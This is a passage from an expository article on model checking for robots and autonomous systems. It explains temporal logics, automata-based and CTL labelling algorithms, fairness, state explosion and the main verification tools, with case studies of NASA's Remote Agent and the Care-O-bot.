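# Model Checking for Robots and Autonomous Systems: From Dependability to Trust, Ethics and Transparency

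## Model checking, robots and the two kinds of property

Model checking automatically checks whether a system can behave in a way its designers want to rule out. An engineer supplies a mathematical model of the system and a precise statement of a property the system should have. A program called a model checker then goes through every behaviour of the model and either confirms that all of them have the property or returns one that does not. Computer scientists invented the method in the early 1980s for systems with many parts running at once, such as circuits and communication protocols. Robotics researchers first used it for dependability, to show that a robot cannot collide, deadlock (halt for good because each part is waiting for another) or miss a deadline. They now also apply it to trust, ethical choice, social norms and transparency.

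These robots are autonomous to some degree. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) defines an autonomous robotic system as a machine that uses artificial intelligence, has a physical presence in the real world and interacts with it. Driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and domestic assistants qualify.

### What goes in and what comes out

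The model consists of states and transitions. A state records the current values of the system's variables and the point its program has reached. A transition is a single step from one state to a possible next one. The standard textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) writes this model as a tuple (S, Act, →, I, AP, L), where S is the set of states, Act the set of actions, → the transitions, and I the states in which the system may start. AP is a set of atomic propositions, which are simple facts such as "the arm is raised", and L labels each state with the facts that are true in it. A state may have several outgoing transitions, and a basic model does not assign them probabilities. Modellers use these alternative transitions to represent whatever the robot's software does not control, such as a person stepping into a corridor.

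A trace is one run through the model, from a starting state to a successor, then to a successor of that, and so on. Robots mostly run until somebody switches them off, so traces are usually infinite. As an invented example, take a hospital cart that carries medicine to a ward:

| State | Facts true in it | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| docked | none | driving |
| driving | moving | approaching, delivering |
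| approaching | moving, person ahead | stopped |
| stopped | person ahead | stopped, driving |
| delivering | delivered | docked |

The other input is the specification, the property to check. Suppose the engineer specifies that whenever a person is ahead, the cart is stationary in the next state. The check fails, and the model checker returns a counterexample, a trace that violates the specification: docked, driving, approaching, stopped, driving. In the last step, the cart moves off although a person was ahead in the previous state. The cart is behaving correctly, because the person has left. The engineer meant only that a *moving* cart with a person ahead is stationary in the next state, and every trace of the model satisfies that.

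A failed check therefore needs investigation. *Principles of Model Checking* lists three possible causes: the design is faulty, the model misrepresents the design, or the property misrepresents what people wanted. A check may also end without a verdict because the model has too many states for the computer's memory. A pass means only that the model has the stated property; a requirement that nobody wrote down stays unchecked. Writing the requirements down formally is also useful in itself. When engineers did so for part of a telephone protocol, they found that 55% of the original informal requirements were inconsistent.

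### Testing, simulation and proof

Testing runs the software on chosen inputs, and simulation runs a model through chosen scenarios, so both cover only a sample of what can happen. Luckcuck and colleagues add that field tests of robots can endanger people and hardware. The faults that testing and simulation miss often depend on timing, as an example in *Principles of Model Checking* shows. Three processes share a number x. One adds 1 if x is below 200, another subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and the last sets x to 0 if it equals 200. x can reach −1, even though these conditions seem to keep it between 0 and 200. This happens if x is 200 and the subtracting process pauses just after making its test. The resetting process then sets x to 0, and the subtracting process resumes and subtracts 1. A tester would have to hit exactly that order of steps, whereas a model checker tries every order. The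 same textbook reports that model checking had exposed a fault in one module of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, and that an identical fault escaped testing and caused a deadlock 96 million km from Earth.

Theorem proving is as thorough as model checking but works differently. *Safe-ROS* (2025), a paper on robots for safety-critical sites, expresses the difference formally. In deductive verification, one writes the system as a formula ψ and proves that ψ implies the property φ. In model checking, a program determines whether φ is true in a model M, written M ⊨ φ. A proof can cover infinitely many data values or a team of any number of robots, where ordinary model checking needs a fixed and finite case, but it requires skilled labour. In *Verification for space robotics*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues attribute the unpopularity of theorem provers among roboticists to how hard non-experts find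 them to use. Some projects use both methods. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), for example, combines them to produce evidence for assurance cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe.

Testing still has a large advantage over model checking because it exercises the real system. A model checker examines a model, so its results are only as reliable as that model. This limitation is smaller when the tool explores the execution paths of the program itself, an approach *Safe-ROS* uses for the part of its robot that enforces safety. Even then, the tool relies on a model of the physical world. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that confidence is highest when engineers apply several methods to each part of a robot, which seems right because testing and model checking have complementary weaknesses.

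### Talking about time

Specifications need to express order in time. Temporal logic does this by extending ordinary logic ("not", "and", "or", "if … then") with operators that refer to later states of a trace.

| Operator | True of a trace when | Robot sentence |
|---|---|---|
| next, X p | p holds in the state after the current one | In the next state the cart is stationary. |
| always, G p | p holds in the current state and all later ones | The cart never touches anyone. |
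| eventually, F p | p holds now or in some later state | The cart delivers the medicine at some point. |
| until, p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that | The robot keeps hold of the table leg until the person is ready to take it. |

The corrected requirement for the cart combines the operators as G((moving ∧ person ahead) → X ¬moving), where ∧ means "and", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

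The table leg example comes from BERT 2, a real robot at the Bristol Robotics Lab that helps a person assemble a table, described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026). The robot should hand over a leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all correct. One might write this as ¬release U ready. But "until" also requires that the person eventually becomes ready, so if the person wanders off for good, the trace violates the formula even though the robot behaved correctly. An engineer who only wants to forbid early release has to allow G ¬release as well. Such mistakes are easy to make, which is one reason a specification needs as much scrutiny as the design.

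The logic with these four operators is linear temporal logic (LTL), and each of its formulas is true or false of a single trace. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes branching futures and puts a letter in front of each operator, A for "in all futures" or E for "in some future". For the cart, EF delivered means that delivery is possible, which is true. AF delivered means that delivery is inevitable, which is false because somebody might stand in the corridor and block the cart forever. AG EF docked is true and means that wherever the cart has got to, it can still get back to the dock. LTL cannot express properties of this last type, as Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) note in *Model Checking*. Other variants add probabilities, as PCTL does, or time limits, as metric temporal logic does. Cardoso and colleagues use metric temporal logic to require an astronaut who starts a survey to be back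 in the habitat within six time units.

Most specifications are either safety or liveness properties. A safety property holds if nothing bad ever happens, written G ¬bad. A liveness property holds if something good eventually happens; Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, define it as the claim that execution "eventually reaches some desirable state". Robots need both, because a cart that never leaves its dock avoids hitting anyone but doesn't do its job.

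Safety and liveness also fail in different ways. A finite trace can refute a safety property, because nothing that happens after the collision can undo it. Refuting F delivered takes an infinite trace, because after any finite one the delivery might still come. In a finite model, this infinite counterexample can take the form of a loop. For the cart, it runs docked, driving, approaching, stopped, and then stopped forever. The engineer has to decide whether that shows a bad design (the cart should find another route) or a missing assumption (people do move on). For most practical purposes, a robot's user wants a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property. "Delivered within ten minutes" has failed for good once ten minutes have passed without a delivery.

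### Where the method came from

Verifying a program in the 1960s and 1970s mostly meant writing a proof by hand, and the classic proof methods suited programs that read an input, compute and halt. Operating systems, however, are meant to keep running. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted a logic of tenses to such programs and reduced the prevailing notions of correctness to two: invariance (a property holds throughout) and eventuality (one situation is sure to follow another). Pnueli defined systems broadly enough to mention robot-driving programs as a possible application. Lamport (2010), in *Temporal Logic*, recalls going to a seminar on the subject expecting another useless formalism. Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and independently Queille and Sifakis in France, then replaced the handwritten proof with a computer search of the finite graph of states. Clarke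 and Emerson coined the name "model checking" from the term in logic for a structure that makes a formula true, a "model" of that formula. According to Clarke and colleagues, Michael Browne added counterexamples to a model checker in 1984. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for their work on model checking.

### How common it is in robotics

Most researchers who apply formal methods (mathematically rigorous techniques for specifying and verifying systems) to robots now use model checking. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) covers 181 papers from 2007 to 2024, selected from 20,764 search results. Of these, 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime verification (monitoring the system as it runs) and 18 used theorem proving, with some papers using more than one. To describe the system, 117 papers used a state-transition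 model like the one for the cart. To state the properties, 90 used temporal logic and 21 used a probabilistic temporal logic. These choices tend to occur together, with 65 papers pairing a state-transition model with temporal logic and 58 of those also using model checking.

The exact shares deserve some caution because the search terms named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving. As Azaiez and colleagues concede, this may favour the three over methods that the search did not name. It cannot explain why model checking is so far ahead of theorem proving, since the search named both. The choice of databases might explain a little of the gap, because the search did not query Springer's directly and Springer publishes the proceedings of many formal-methods conferences. Still, the earlier survey by Luckcuck and colleagues, which used a different search and covered only 63 papers,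 found the same order, with 32 papers on model checking and 3 on theorem proving. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap is that model checking can be explained to a client as "exhaustive testing".

### The layers of a robot

Robot software is modular, and most of it divides roughly into perception, decision and control. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into facts about the surroundings. Decision uses those facts to choose a goal or a plan. Control turns the plan into commands for motors and grippers.

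Engineers build these layers with two techniques. Symbolic components follow explicit rules or logic that a person can read, while learned components, usually neural networks, get their behaviour from training data. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice as a compromise, in which symbolic approaches are often more transparent and easier to verify while learned ones typically scale better. Learning suits perception best. One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and uses neural networks to interpret sonar. Another is the Care-O-bot, a domestic assistant that chooses its behaviour by rules, and researchers applied model checking to its decision-making. Machine learning was not central in eight of the eleven example systems in their report, but specialists in verification chose those examples and may well have favoured robots they could analyse. Learning can also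 be used outside perception, and Azaiez and colleagues suspect that navigation and control increasingly rely on it, though their evidence is indirect.

The division matters because formal methods suit some layers better than others. Cardoso and colleagues assessed the parts of a simple planetary rover and judged formal methods applicable to the planner and the agent that selects a plan. They listed only testing for the vision system, and only testing and simulation for the hardware interface. So a typical result concerns the decision layer and assumes that perception is correct. For example, a proof that the cart stops when "person ahead" is true does not cover cases where the camera misses the person.

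### Dependability and human values

The established definition of dependability, from Avizienis, Laprie and Randell's *Dependability and its Threats*, is the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Service is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure occurs when that behaviour departs from the system's purpose, even if the system follows a specification that described the purpose badly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists reliability, availability, safety, integrity and maintainability among the attributes of dependability. "Safety" there means freedom from serious harm, which is narrower than a safety property in temporal logic, where the "bad thing" may be as harmless as a light of the wrong colour.

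In *Verification of Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, a talk at the Alpine Verification Meeting in November 2017, Huang (2017) divided the properties one might verify in a robot into "dependability (or reliability)" and human values, such as trustworthiness, morality, ethics and transparency. The slide gives no test for telling the two kinds apart, but a workable reading is that dependability properties concern whether the system works correctly and safely, while human-value properties concern what people value in its conduct.

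The two kinds of property overlap. Farrell and colleagues define trustworthiness by four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Prevention of harm could also be classed under dependability, whose own definition already contains the word "trusted". Properties of both kinds can also have the same logical form. "The cart never enters a lift while the doors are closing" and "the cart never enters an occupied bedroom without announcing itself" are both safety properties of the form G ¬bad, and a model checker treats them identically. Some human values do require new operators, for instance to express what one party believes about another. The more common difficulty is defining the atomic propositions. A sensor can usually determine whether the doors are closing, but somebody has to decide what counts as a fair choice or an adequate explanation before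 a model checker can check for it.

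## How a model checker reaches its verdict

Once somebody has defined the atomic propositions and written down the property, the model checker mechanically searches a finite graph to determine whether all behaviours have that property. The search works differently for LTL and CTL. A small model of an invented household robot, which should warn people who leave the fridge door open, can illustrate both. Researchers have checked similar rules for the Care-O-bot with a much larger model.

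### The robot and the fridge

The robot is always in one of three modes: idle, fetch (running an errand) or warn. The fridge door is either open or closed, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 states.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| idle, closed | idle closed; fetch closed; idle open |
| fetch, closed | idle closed; fetch open |
| warn, closed | idle closed |
| idle, open | fetch open; warn open |
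| fetch, open | idle open |
| warn, open | warn open; warn closed |

The robot starts idle with the door closed. People can open the door while the robot is idle or on an errand, and the model assumes that they close it only when the robot warns them. When the robot is idle and the door is open, the model allows it either to start an errand or to give a warning. The specification is G(open → F warn), which means that whenever the door is open, the robot eventually gives a warning.

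### Looking for a trace that breaks the rule

The LTL method searches for a violation, so it begins by negating the specification. The negation of G(open → F warn) is equivalent to F(open ∧ G ¬warn), which is true of a trace if at some point the door is open and the robot never warns from then on. If no trace of the model satisfies the negated formula, every trace satisfies the original one.

The model checker then turns the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that recognises infinite sequences. It is a tuple (Σ, Q, Q₀, δ, F) with an alphabet Σ, states Q, starting states Q₀, a transition function δ and a set F of accepting states. Here each letter is the set of facts true in one state of the model, so the automaton reads a trace one state at a time. An infinite trace has no end, so acceptance cannot depend on where the automaton finishes. The automaton accepts a trace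 if at least one of its runs on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, pictures a green light that is on whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, so a run is accepting if the light comes on infinitely many times.

Two states are enough for the fridge formula:

| Automaton state | Facts it reads | Next automaton state |
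|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | door open, no warning | q₀ or q₁ |
| q₀ (start) | anything else | q₀ |
| q₁ (accepting) | no warning | q₁ |
| q₁ (accepting) | warning | none, so the run ends |

Moving to q₁ amounts to guessing that the robot will never warn again. If the guess is wrong, the run ends at the next warning, but another run that stayed in q₀ can still make the guess later. The automaton must allow such choices because a trace that breaks the fridge rule contains only finitely many warnings, and Vardi proves that no Büchi automaton without them can recognise the sequences in which a given symbol occurs only finitely often.

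For longer formulas, the translation unfolds the operators one step at a time. For example, p U q is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and p U q is true in the next state. Each state of the automaton records which parts of the formula the rest of the trace must satisfy. The accepting states rule out runs that postpone q forever. A formula with n parts has 2ⁿ sets of parts, so the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula.

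The model checker then builds the product of the model and the automaton. Each state of the product pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton. When the model takes a step, the automaton reads the facts that are true in the new state and moves accordingly. Of the 6 × 2 = 12 pairs, 8 are reachable from the start. Only two of these contain q₁, (idle open, q₁) and (fetch open, q₁), and each leads to the other.

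Those two pairs form a reachable accepting cycle, which is what the search looks for. The model checker takes the model state from each pair and returns the resulting sequence as the counterexample. The robot is first idle with the door closed. The door then opens and stays open while the robot alternates between idle and fetch forever and never gives the warning.

In any finite model, it is enough to search for reachable accepting cycles. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often must visit one of them twice, because there are only finitely many, and the stretch between the two visits is a cycle. Conversely, repeating a reachable accepting cycle forever gives a violating trace. If there is no such cycle, the property holds. Fisher and Dennis give an example in *Verifiable Autonomy* where the property holds. Their program sets x to a random number from 1 to 4 and moves it one step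 at a time towards 2, and the requirement is that x eventually equals 2. The automaton for the negation accepts only traces in which x is never 2, and no run of the program produces such a trace.

Negating the formula adds only one symbol and avoids the need to complement an automaton. One could instead build an automaton for the permitted traces and check whether it accepts all the model's traces, but this would generally require its complement, an automaton that accepts everything the first one rejects. As Vardi explains, complementing the automaton would add a second exponential to the one already incurred in translating the formula.

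The lecture *Automata-Based LTL Model Checking* describes an efficient way to find the cycle, called nested depth-first search. An outer search explores the product. Each time it is about to backtrack from an accepting state, an inner search looks for a path from that state back to itself, skipping all states that earlier inner searches visited. The searches together visit each state at most twice, so the total time is proportional to the size of the product. Starting a fresh search from every reachable accepting state would also find the cycle, but it could explore the same graph once per accepting state.

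The tool can also check "on the fly", generating pairs as the search reaches them instead of building the whole product first. It can stop at the first accepting cycle, so it may find a fault after a small part of the search, but it must cover every reachable pair to confirm that a design is correct.

### Repairing the robot or the assumptions

An engineer can remove the counterexample by changing the robot. Suppose a priority rule makes the robot warn whenever it is idle with the door open. This deletes the transition from "idle, open" to "fetch, open", which breaks the only accepting cycle, so the specification passes. The repair relies on the real software enforcing the rule every time, even when somebody has asked for an urgent errand, and on the robot's sensors detecting the open door.

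The alternative is to leave the robot unchanged and add a fairness assumption, which makes the model checker ignore traces in which an option keeps arising but the robot never takes it. Here the assumption is GF(idle ∧ open) → GF warn, where GF means "infinitely often". This excludes the counterexample, in which the robot is idle with the door open infinitely often but never warns. Every remaining trace satisfies the specification.

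The exact kind of fairness matters. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, distinguish three kinds, stated for processes that run side by side:

| Assumption | What it requires of each process | Does it exclude the fridge loop? |
|---|---|---|
| impartiality | It runs infinitely often. | yes |
| justice | It is infinitely often unable to run, or it runs infinitely often. | no |
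| fairness (now usually "strong fairness") | If it is infinitely often able to run, it runs infinitely often. | yes |

An engineer can treat warning as a process, which is unable to run during each errand in the loop. The loop is therefore just, so assuming only justice does not rule out the counterexample. Impartiality rules it out but is too strong an assumption, because it would require the robot to warn infinitely often even in a house where nobody opens the fridge. The specification would then hold in any model, because a trace with infinitely many warnings always has another one to come.

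Strong fairness avoids that, but it still assumes much of what the engineer wanted to show. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that tosses a coin each time it is idle, since the coin will eventually come up "warn" with probability 1, but it is false for a robot whose scheduler always ranks errands first. It also sets no deadline, so a robot that runs a thousand errands before warning counts as fair. To find out how long the wait is likely to be, the engineer needs a model with probabilities, such as those that the tool PRISM analyses numerically. For a warning that matters, the priority rule is the better repair because engineers can enforce it in the code.

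Fairness assumptions are more convincing for things outside the designer's control. Clarke and colleagues used one when they checked the alternating bit protocol, a method of sending messages over an unreliable channel. In their 251-state model, the requirement that every message eventually arrives failed because the channel could lose or garble the same message every time the sender repeated it. The requirement held once they restricted the check to fair traces. They gave up little by assuming fairness, since no protocol can get a message through a channel that never works.

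Both repairs depend on every errand ending, which the model guarantees because "fetch, open" leads only to "idle, open". If the engineer adds the possibility that the robot's arm jams and the errand goes on forever, the specification fails again under either repair. The result also depends on the assumption that people close the door only when warned. If they can close it unprompted during an errand, the check fails on traces in which the robot did nothing wrong. The engineer then has to weaken the specification to G(open → F(warn ∨ ¬open)), where ∨ means "or".

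### Labelling the states for CTL

In CTL the same requirement is AG(open → AF warn). The model checker can work directly on the six states, without an automaton or a product. In the method of Clarke and colleagues, it breaks the formula into subformulas and works from the smallest up to the whole formula. For each subformula, it uses the earlier labels to find and label every state in which that subformula is true.

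The labels for "open" and "warn" come with the model. AF warn, "in every future the robot eventually warns", is plainly true in the two warn states. For the others, the algorithm runs a depth-first search. From "idle, open" it goes to "fetch, open", and from there back to "idle, open", which it has not finished with. It has therefore found a cycle without a warning, and AF warn is false in both states. It is also false in "idle, closed" and "fetch, closed", because the door might stay closed forever. The remaining labels follow:

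| State | AF warn | open → AF warn | AG(open → AF warn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle, closed | false | true | false |
| fetch, closed | false | true | false |
| warn, closed | true | true | false |
| idle, open | false | false | false |
| fetch, open | false | false | false |
| warn, open | true | true | false |

The last column is false everywhere because the robot can reach "idle, open", where the middle formula is false, from any state. The specification fails in the starting state, so it fails for the model, as it did with LTL. With the priority rule, "idle, open" leads only to a warning. AF warn becomes true there and in "fetch, open", and the last column becomes true in all six states.

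The original model does satisfy AG(open → EF warn), which requires only that a warning remain possible whenever open holds. Nothing in the model forces the robot to give that warning.

CTL cannot express that something eventually happens on all fair traces. Clarke and colleagues therefore redefined A and E to range over fair traces only. The algorithm finds the states that have a fair future by looking for strongly connected components, which are groups of states in which each can reach all the others. A component is fair if, for each condition that must hold infinitely often, it contains a state satisfying that condition. A state has a fair future if it can reach a fair component. This method handles impartiality and justice. Strong fairness, which the fridge needs, requires an extension that Clarke and colleagues outlined but had not yet found it necessary to implement.

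### What the two methods cost

CTL checking takes time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the total number of states and transitions, or O(|φ| · (|S| + |R|)), where R is the set of transitions. The fridge model has 6 states and 11 transitions, and the formula has five parts, so the labelling needs about 5 × 17 = 85 elementary steps.

Checking an LTL formula takes O(|M| · 2^O(|φ|)) time, where |M| is the size of the model and |φ| is the size of the formula. The time grows linearly with the model but exponentially with the formula, because the automaton built from the formula can be exponentially larger than the formula itself. The problem is also PSPACE-complete, which means that a computer can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the input, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem a computer can solve within such a limit. Computer scientists do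 not expect any PSPACE-complete problem to have a polynomial-time algorithm.

In theory this favours CTL, and in 1986 Clarke and colleagues ruled out linear-time logic, citing its high complexity. Ten years later, Vardi reported that researchers regarded the exponential complexity as reasonable, since specifications are usually short. Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi write in *Verification* that the exponential blow-up in the formula rarely appears in practice, and that LTL checking is hard because of its linear dependence on the model, which is much bigger than the formula. So the choice between the logics depends mostly on what the engineer wants to express. Model checking for CTL*, which combines the two logics, is also PSPACE-complete.

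Safety properties, which a finite trace can violate, take less computation to check than liveness properties in either case. The tool only has to check whether a bad state is reachable and does not need to search for cycles.

### State explosion

An algorithm that is linear in the size of the model is of little use if the model is enormous, and the number of states in a model grows exponentially with the number of its components. This is called state explosion. If a robot has ten components with ten states each, it has 10¹⁰ possible combinations of states. Storing them all at 100 bytes per state would take a terabyte, and an eleventh component of the same size would raise that to ten terabytes. Even the fridge robot's model grows from 6 states to 60 with a battery gauge that has ten levels, and to 300 if it also tracks which of five rooms a person is in.

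Many of the combinations are often unreachable, but this doesn't reduce the number enough. In 1986, Clarke and colleagues thought their technique would be useful for systems of up to a few thousand states. Much of the research on model checking since then has been about handling larger systems, and four approaches are especially common.

**Symbolic sets.** A symbolic model checker stores a whole set of states as a Boolean formula, whereas an explicit-state one stores each state it visits separately. In the fridge model, the formula "open" stands for three states. In the system with ten components, "component 1 is in its first state" stands for 10⁹ states and is just as short. The tool can compute all the predecessors of a set in one operation, which suits CTL labelling. To find where AF warn is true, it starts with the formula for "warn" and repeatedly adds all states whose every successor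 is already in the set, until nothing changes. The formulas are usually stored as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that share the repeated parts of a formula. The verdict is as reliable as with explicit states, but memory use is hard to predict. The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order in which the tool considers the variables, and for some functions, such as multiplication, every order gives a huge diagram.

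**Partial-order reduction.** Much of the state explosion comes from steps whose order makes no difference. Suppose ten components each take one step, independently of the others. The steps can happen in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and all end in the same one. A model checker that follows a single order visits only 11 states. This is valid only if the order doesn't affect whether the property holds, so engineers generally have to avoid the "next" operator, which can be used to count individual steps. The reduction also helps little when the components constantly affect one another.

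**Bounded search** looks only for counterexamples up to a certain length k. The tool writes "there is a violating trace of at most k states, possibly ending in a loop" as one large Boolean formula and passes it to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For the fridge robot, the solver finds nothing at k = 2, but at k = 3 it finds the trace idle closed, idle open, fetch open, which then loops back to idle open. Bounded search often finds faults quickly in models that are too large for the other methods, but it doesn't guarantee that a model has no violations. If the solver finds nothing for k = 50, a violation may still need 51 states, unless somebody can show that 50 is enough for this model.

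**Counterexample-guided abstraction.** An abstraction merges states to make the model smaller. For the robot with the priority rule, it could merge "idle, open" and "fetch, open" into a single state, "open without a warning". The merged state has a transition to itself, because an errand can end with the door still open. The model checker therefore reports that the robot might stay there forever. Replaying this trace on the detailed model shows that the robot has to warn after at most two steps, so the counterexample is spurious. The tool then splits the merged state back into the original two and repeats the check, which passes. In a large system, most of the merged states may never need splitting.

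Merging can add behaviours to the model but never removes any, so if every trace of the abstract model has a property, every trace of the detailed one has it too. This does not hold for properties such as EF warn, which requires only that some trace reach a warning, because that trace might exist only in the abstract model. For systems with infinitely many states, the cycle of checking and splitting may never end.

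None of these techniques removes the need for a small model. Cardoso and colleagues note that engineers often have to leave out precise details of a system to keep the check within time and memory limits.

### The tools and their input

A roboticist who wants to use model checking usually picks an existing tool, and the choice determines how to write the model:

| Tool | Input for the system | Input for the property |
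|---|---|---|
| SPIN | concurrent processes that exchange messages or share variables, in the language Promela | LTL formulas, or assertions in the code |
| NuSMV and its successor nuXmv | variables with rules for their next values, in the language SMV | CTL or LTL formulas |
| UPPAAL | timed automata, which are state machines with clocks | a restricted form of CTL, with conditions on clocks |
| FDR | processes in the algebra CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes) | another CSP process, which describes the permitted behaviour |

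SPIN, the standard example of an explicit-state LTL checker, translates a formula into a "never claim", a piece of Promela that encodes the Büchi automaton for behaviour that should never occur. The strong fairness assumption for the fridge has the form GFa → GFb, and Spot's *Translating an LTL formula into a never claim* shows how another program turns this form into a never claim with four states. Course slides from the University of Oslo (2017) list partial-order reduction and bitstate hashing among SPIN's optimisations. Bitstate hashing saves memory by recording a visited state as little more than a mark in a table, but two states can share a mark, so SPIN may skip one of them and miss a fault.

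NuSMV works symbolically and can also do bounded search. Its extension, nuXmv, also handles variables with infinitely many possible values, such as integers and real numbers. UPPAAL is well suited to checking deadlines. If the robot has to warn within 30 seconds of the door opening, the engineer adds a clock that starts when the door opens. A clock has infinitely many possible values, so UPPAAL groups them into a finite number of ranges.

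FDR checks refinement instead of properties stated in temporal logic. A system process refines a specification process if the specification allows everything the system can do. If FDR compares only finite traces, a robot that does nothing passes, so FDR can also compare what each process may refuse to do. This exposes a robot that refuses to warn.

All four tools check a separately written model, while a program model checker such as Java PathFinder runs the robot's software itself. Fisher and Dennis explain that Java PathFinder uses a modified Java virtual machine, which records each choice the program makes and can backtrack to try the others. Meanwhile, a second component steps through the automaton for the negated property. But program model checking is much slower. Checks with AJPF, a version of Java PathFinder for decision-making programs, take minutes or hours when SPIN or NuSMV would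 take seconds.

Even seconds can be too long if the robot itself runs the model checker. *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which SPIN planned overtaking manoeuvres for a simulated car. Verification took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model took about 3 seconds, which was unacceptable on a busy road. The team therefore wrote their own small model checker and ran it on board a wheeled robot. Its model's 15 states represent where the robot could be after various turns, and the robot's laser scanner determines which are safe. The specification is deliberately the opposite of what the robot needs: the robot never reaches a safe place from which it can drive straight on. A counterexample is therefore a plan of one to three steps for getting away from the obstacle. In a cul-de-sac test, the robot did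 better than one that could plan only one step ahead, and the method worked in near real time.

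## Building a model of a robot and checking its dependability

All of these methods start from a model, which somebody has to build by deciding which facts about the robot become variables, how finely to divide time and space, and what the people nearby may do. Most of the difficulties in the case studies below come from these decisions, not from the search.

### What goes into the model

Modellers usually keep almost all of the robot's decision logic and reduce the rest, sometimes drastically, to what the decisions depend on. The Care-O-bot, the domestic assistant with the fridge rule, drives to the living room by planning a path, locating itself with laser range-finders and steering around obstacles. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues modelled this journey as one step that sets the variable "location" to "livingroom". They left out delays of up to a minute and represented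 an hour's wait with five values at 15-minute intervals.

Each detail left out of the model removes a way for the modelled robot to fail. If the model treats every journey as a single step that always succeeds, the robot can't get stuck on a rug, so passing the check doesn't show that the real robot won't. This is acceptable if somebody tests the driving separately.

The robot's surroundings are harder to model because there is no source code to work from. The most cautious choice is to let every sensor take any value at any moment, so that the doorbell may ring forever and the fridge may open and close at every step. A robot that passes in such a house should also pass in a real one, if the rest of the model is right, but it may fail because of a sequence of events that no household would produce. Modelling a person who picks from a list of activities gives fewer false alarms, but a pass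 then covers only people who keep to the list. The narrowest choice is to replay a recording of one real person.

### By hand, from a design language or from code

An engineer who builds a model by hand reads the design or the program and rewrites it in the model checker's language. This gives the engineer close control over the model's size, but it is slow and may introduce errors.

With a design language, engineers don't have to translate a robot's design into a formal model by hand. In RoboChart, developed at the University of York, they draw the robot's software as state machines with clocks and deadlines. A separate block lists what the hardware offers, such as an "obstacle" event or a "move" operation, without describing how the hardware does it. Its software, RoboTool, generates a CSP process that FDR can check. Each diagram has one mathematical meaning, so two engineers cannot translate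 it differently. Researchers also use RoboChart when they check social and legal norms. The check applies only to the design, so programmers can still introduce faults when they write the code.

Extracting the model from the code closes that gap, but code contains much detail that is irrelevant to the property being checked. A person or a tool has to remove enough of that detail for the search to finish.

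### The Remote Agent

NASA tried both manual modelling and translation from a programming language on the Remote Agent, the software that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for part of May 1999. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes both attempts. They concern the software's Executive, which carries out plans by running many tasks at once. One task may need a camera on while another needs it off, so each task first has to lock the condition it needs in a shared table. A background process called the daemon sleeps until something changes, then compares the table with a database of the spacecraft's actual state and interrupts any task whose condition no longer holds.

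In April and May 1997, the team reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP to 500 lines of Promela, keeping little besides the operations on the lock table. They checked that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that if a locked condition breaks, the tasks relying on it eventually stop. SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, in 0.5 to 20 seconds. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week.

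They found five errors. One broke the rule about locks, three broke the rule about stopping tasks, and the last only wasted time. The most instructive error involves the daemon, which compares event counts before going to sleep to see whether anything has happened since its last check. If an event arrives after the comparison but before the daemon falls asleep, the daemon misses it and the broken condition goes unnoticed. Putting both steps in a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes cannot interrupt, fixes the error.

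Another part of the Executive had the same flaw, and it caused the deadlock in space less than a day after the Remote Agent took control. Two tasks each waited for an event that only the other could send. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not triggered the deadlock. The 1997 check could not have caught the flaw because programmers wrote that part of the code later.

NASA's verification group then spent a weekend trying to find the fault without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a small Java model from these lines, and an early version of Java PathFinder, which then translated Java into Promela, found the deadlock. The group already knew that the failure involved communication between the Planner and the Executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. The model checker therefore confirmed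 an informed suspicion, which was useful but a more modest achievement than finding the fault in the whole program.

The event counter shows why abstraction needs care. It grows without limit, so a model that kept the exact count would have infinitely many states. The group first made it count 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again, which meant that three events left it unchanged, and they had no proof that this was harmless. They later built a tool that replaces the counter with yes-or-no facts such as "the task's stored count equals the current count". A new event makes equal counts unequal, but if they already differ, the tool generally allows either result. This can add behaviours to the model but does not hide any, and the tool checks the replacement automatically.

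The 1997 abstraction had no such guarantee. Every error found in the Promela model was also an error in the LISP code, but the team acknowledged that the simplification could have hidden others.

### The Care-O-bot's rules

The Care-O-bot works in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a suburban home with more than 50 sensors. It chooses its behaviour using 31 default rules, each with a condition and a list of actions. For example, if the tray is raised and empty, the robot turns its light yellow, lowers the tray and turns the light white.

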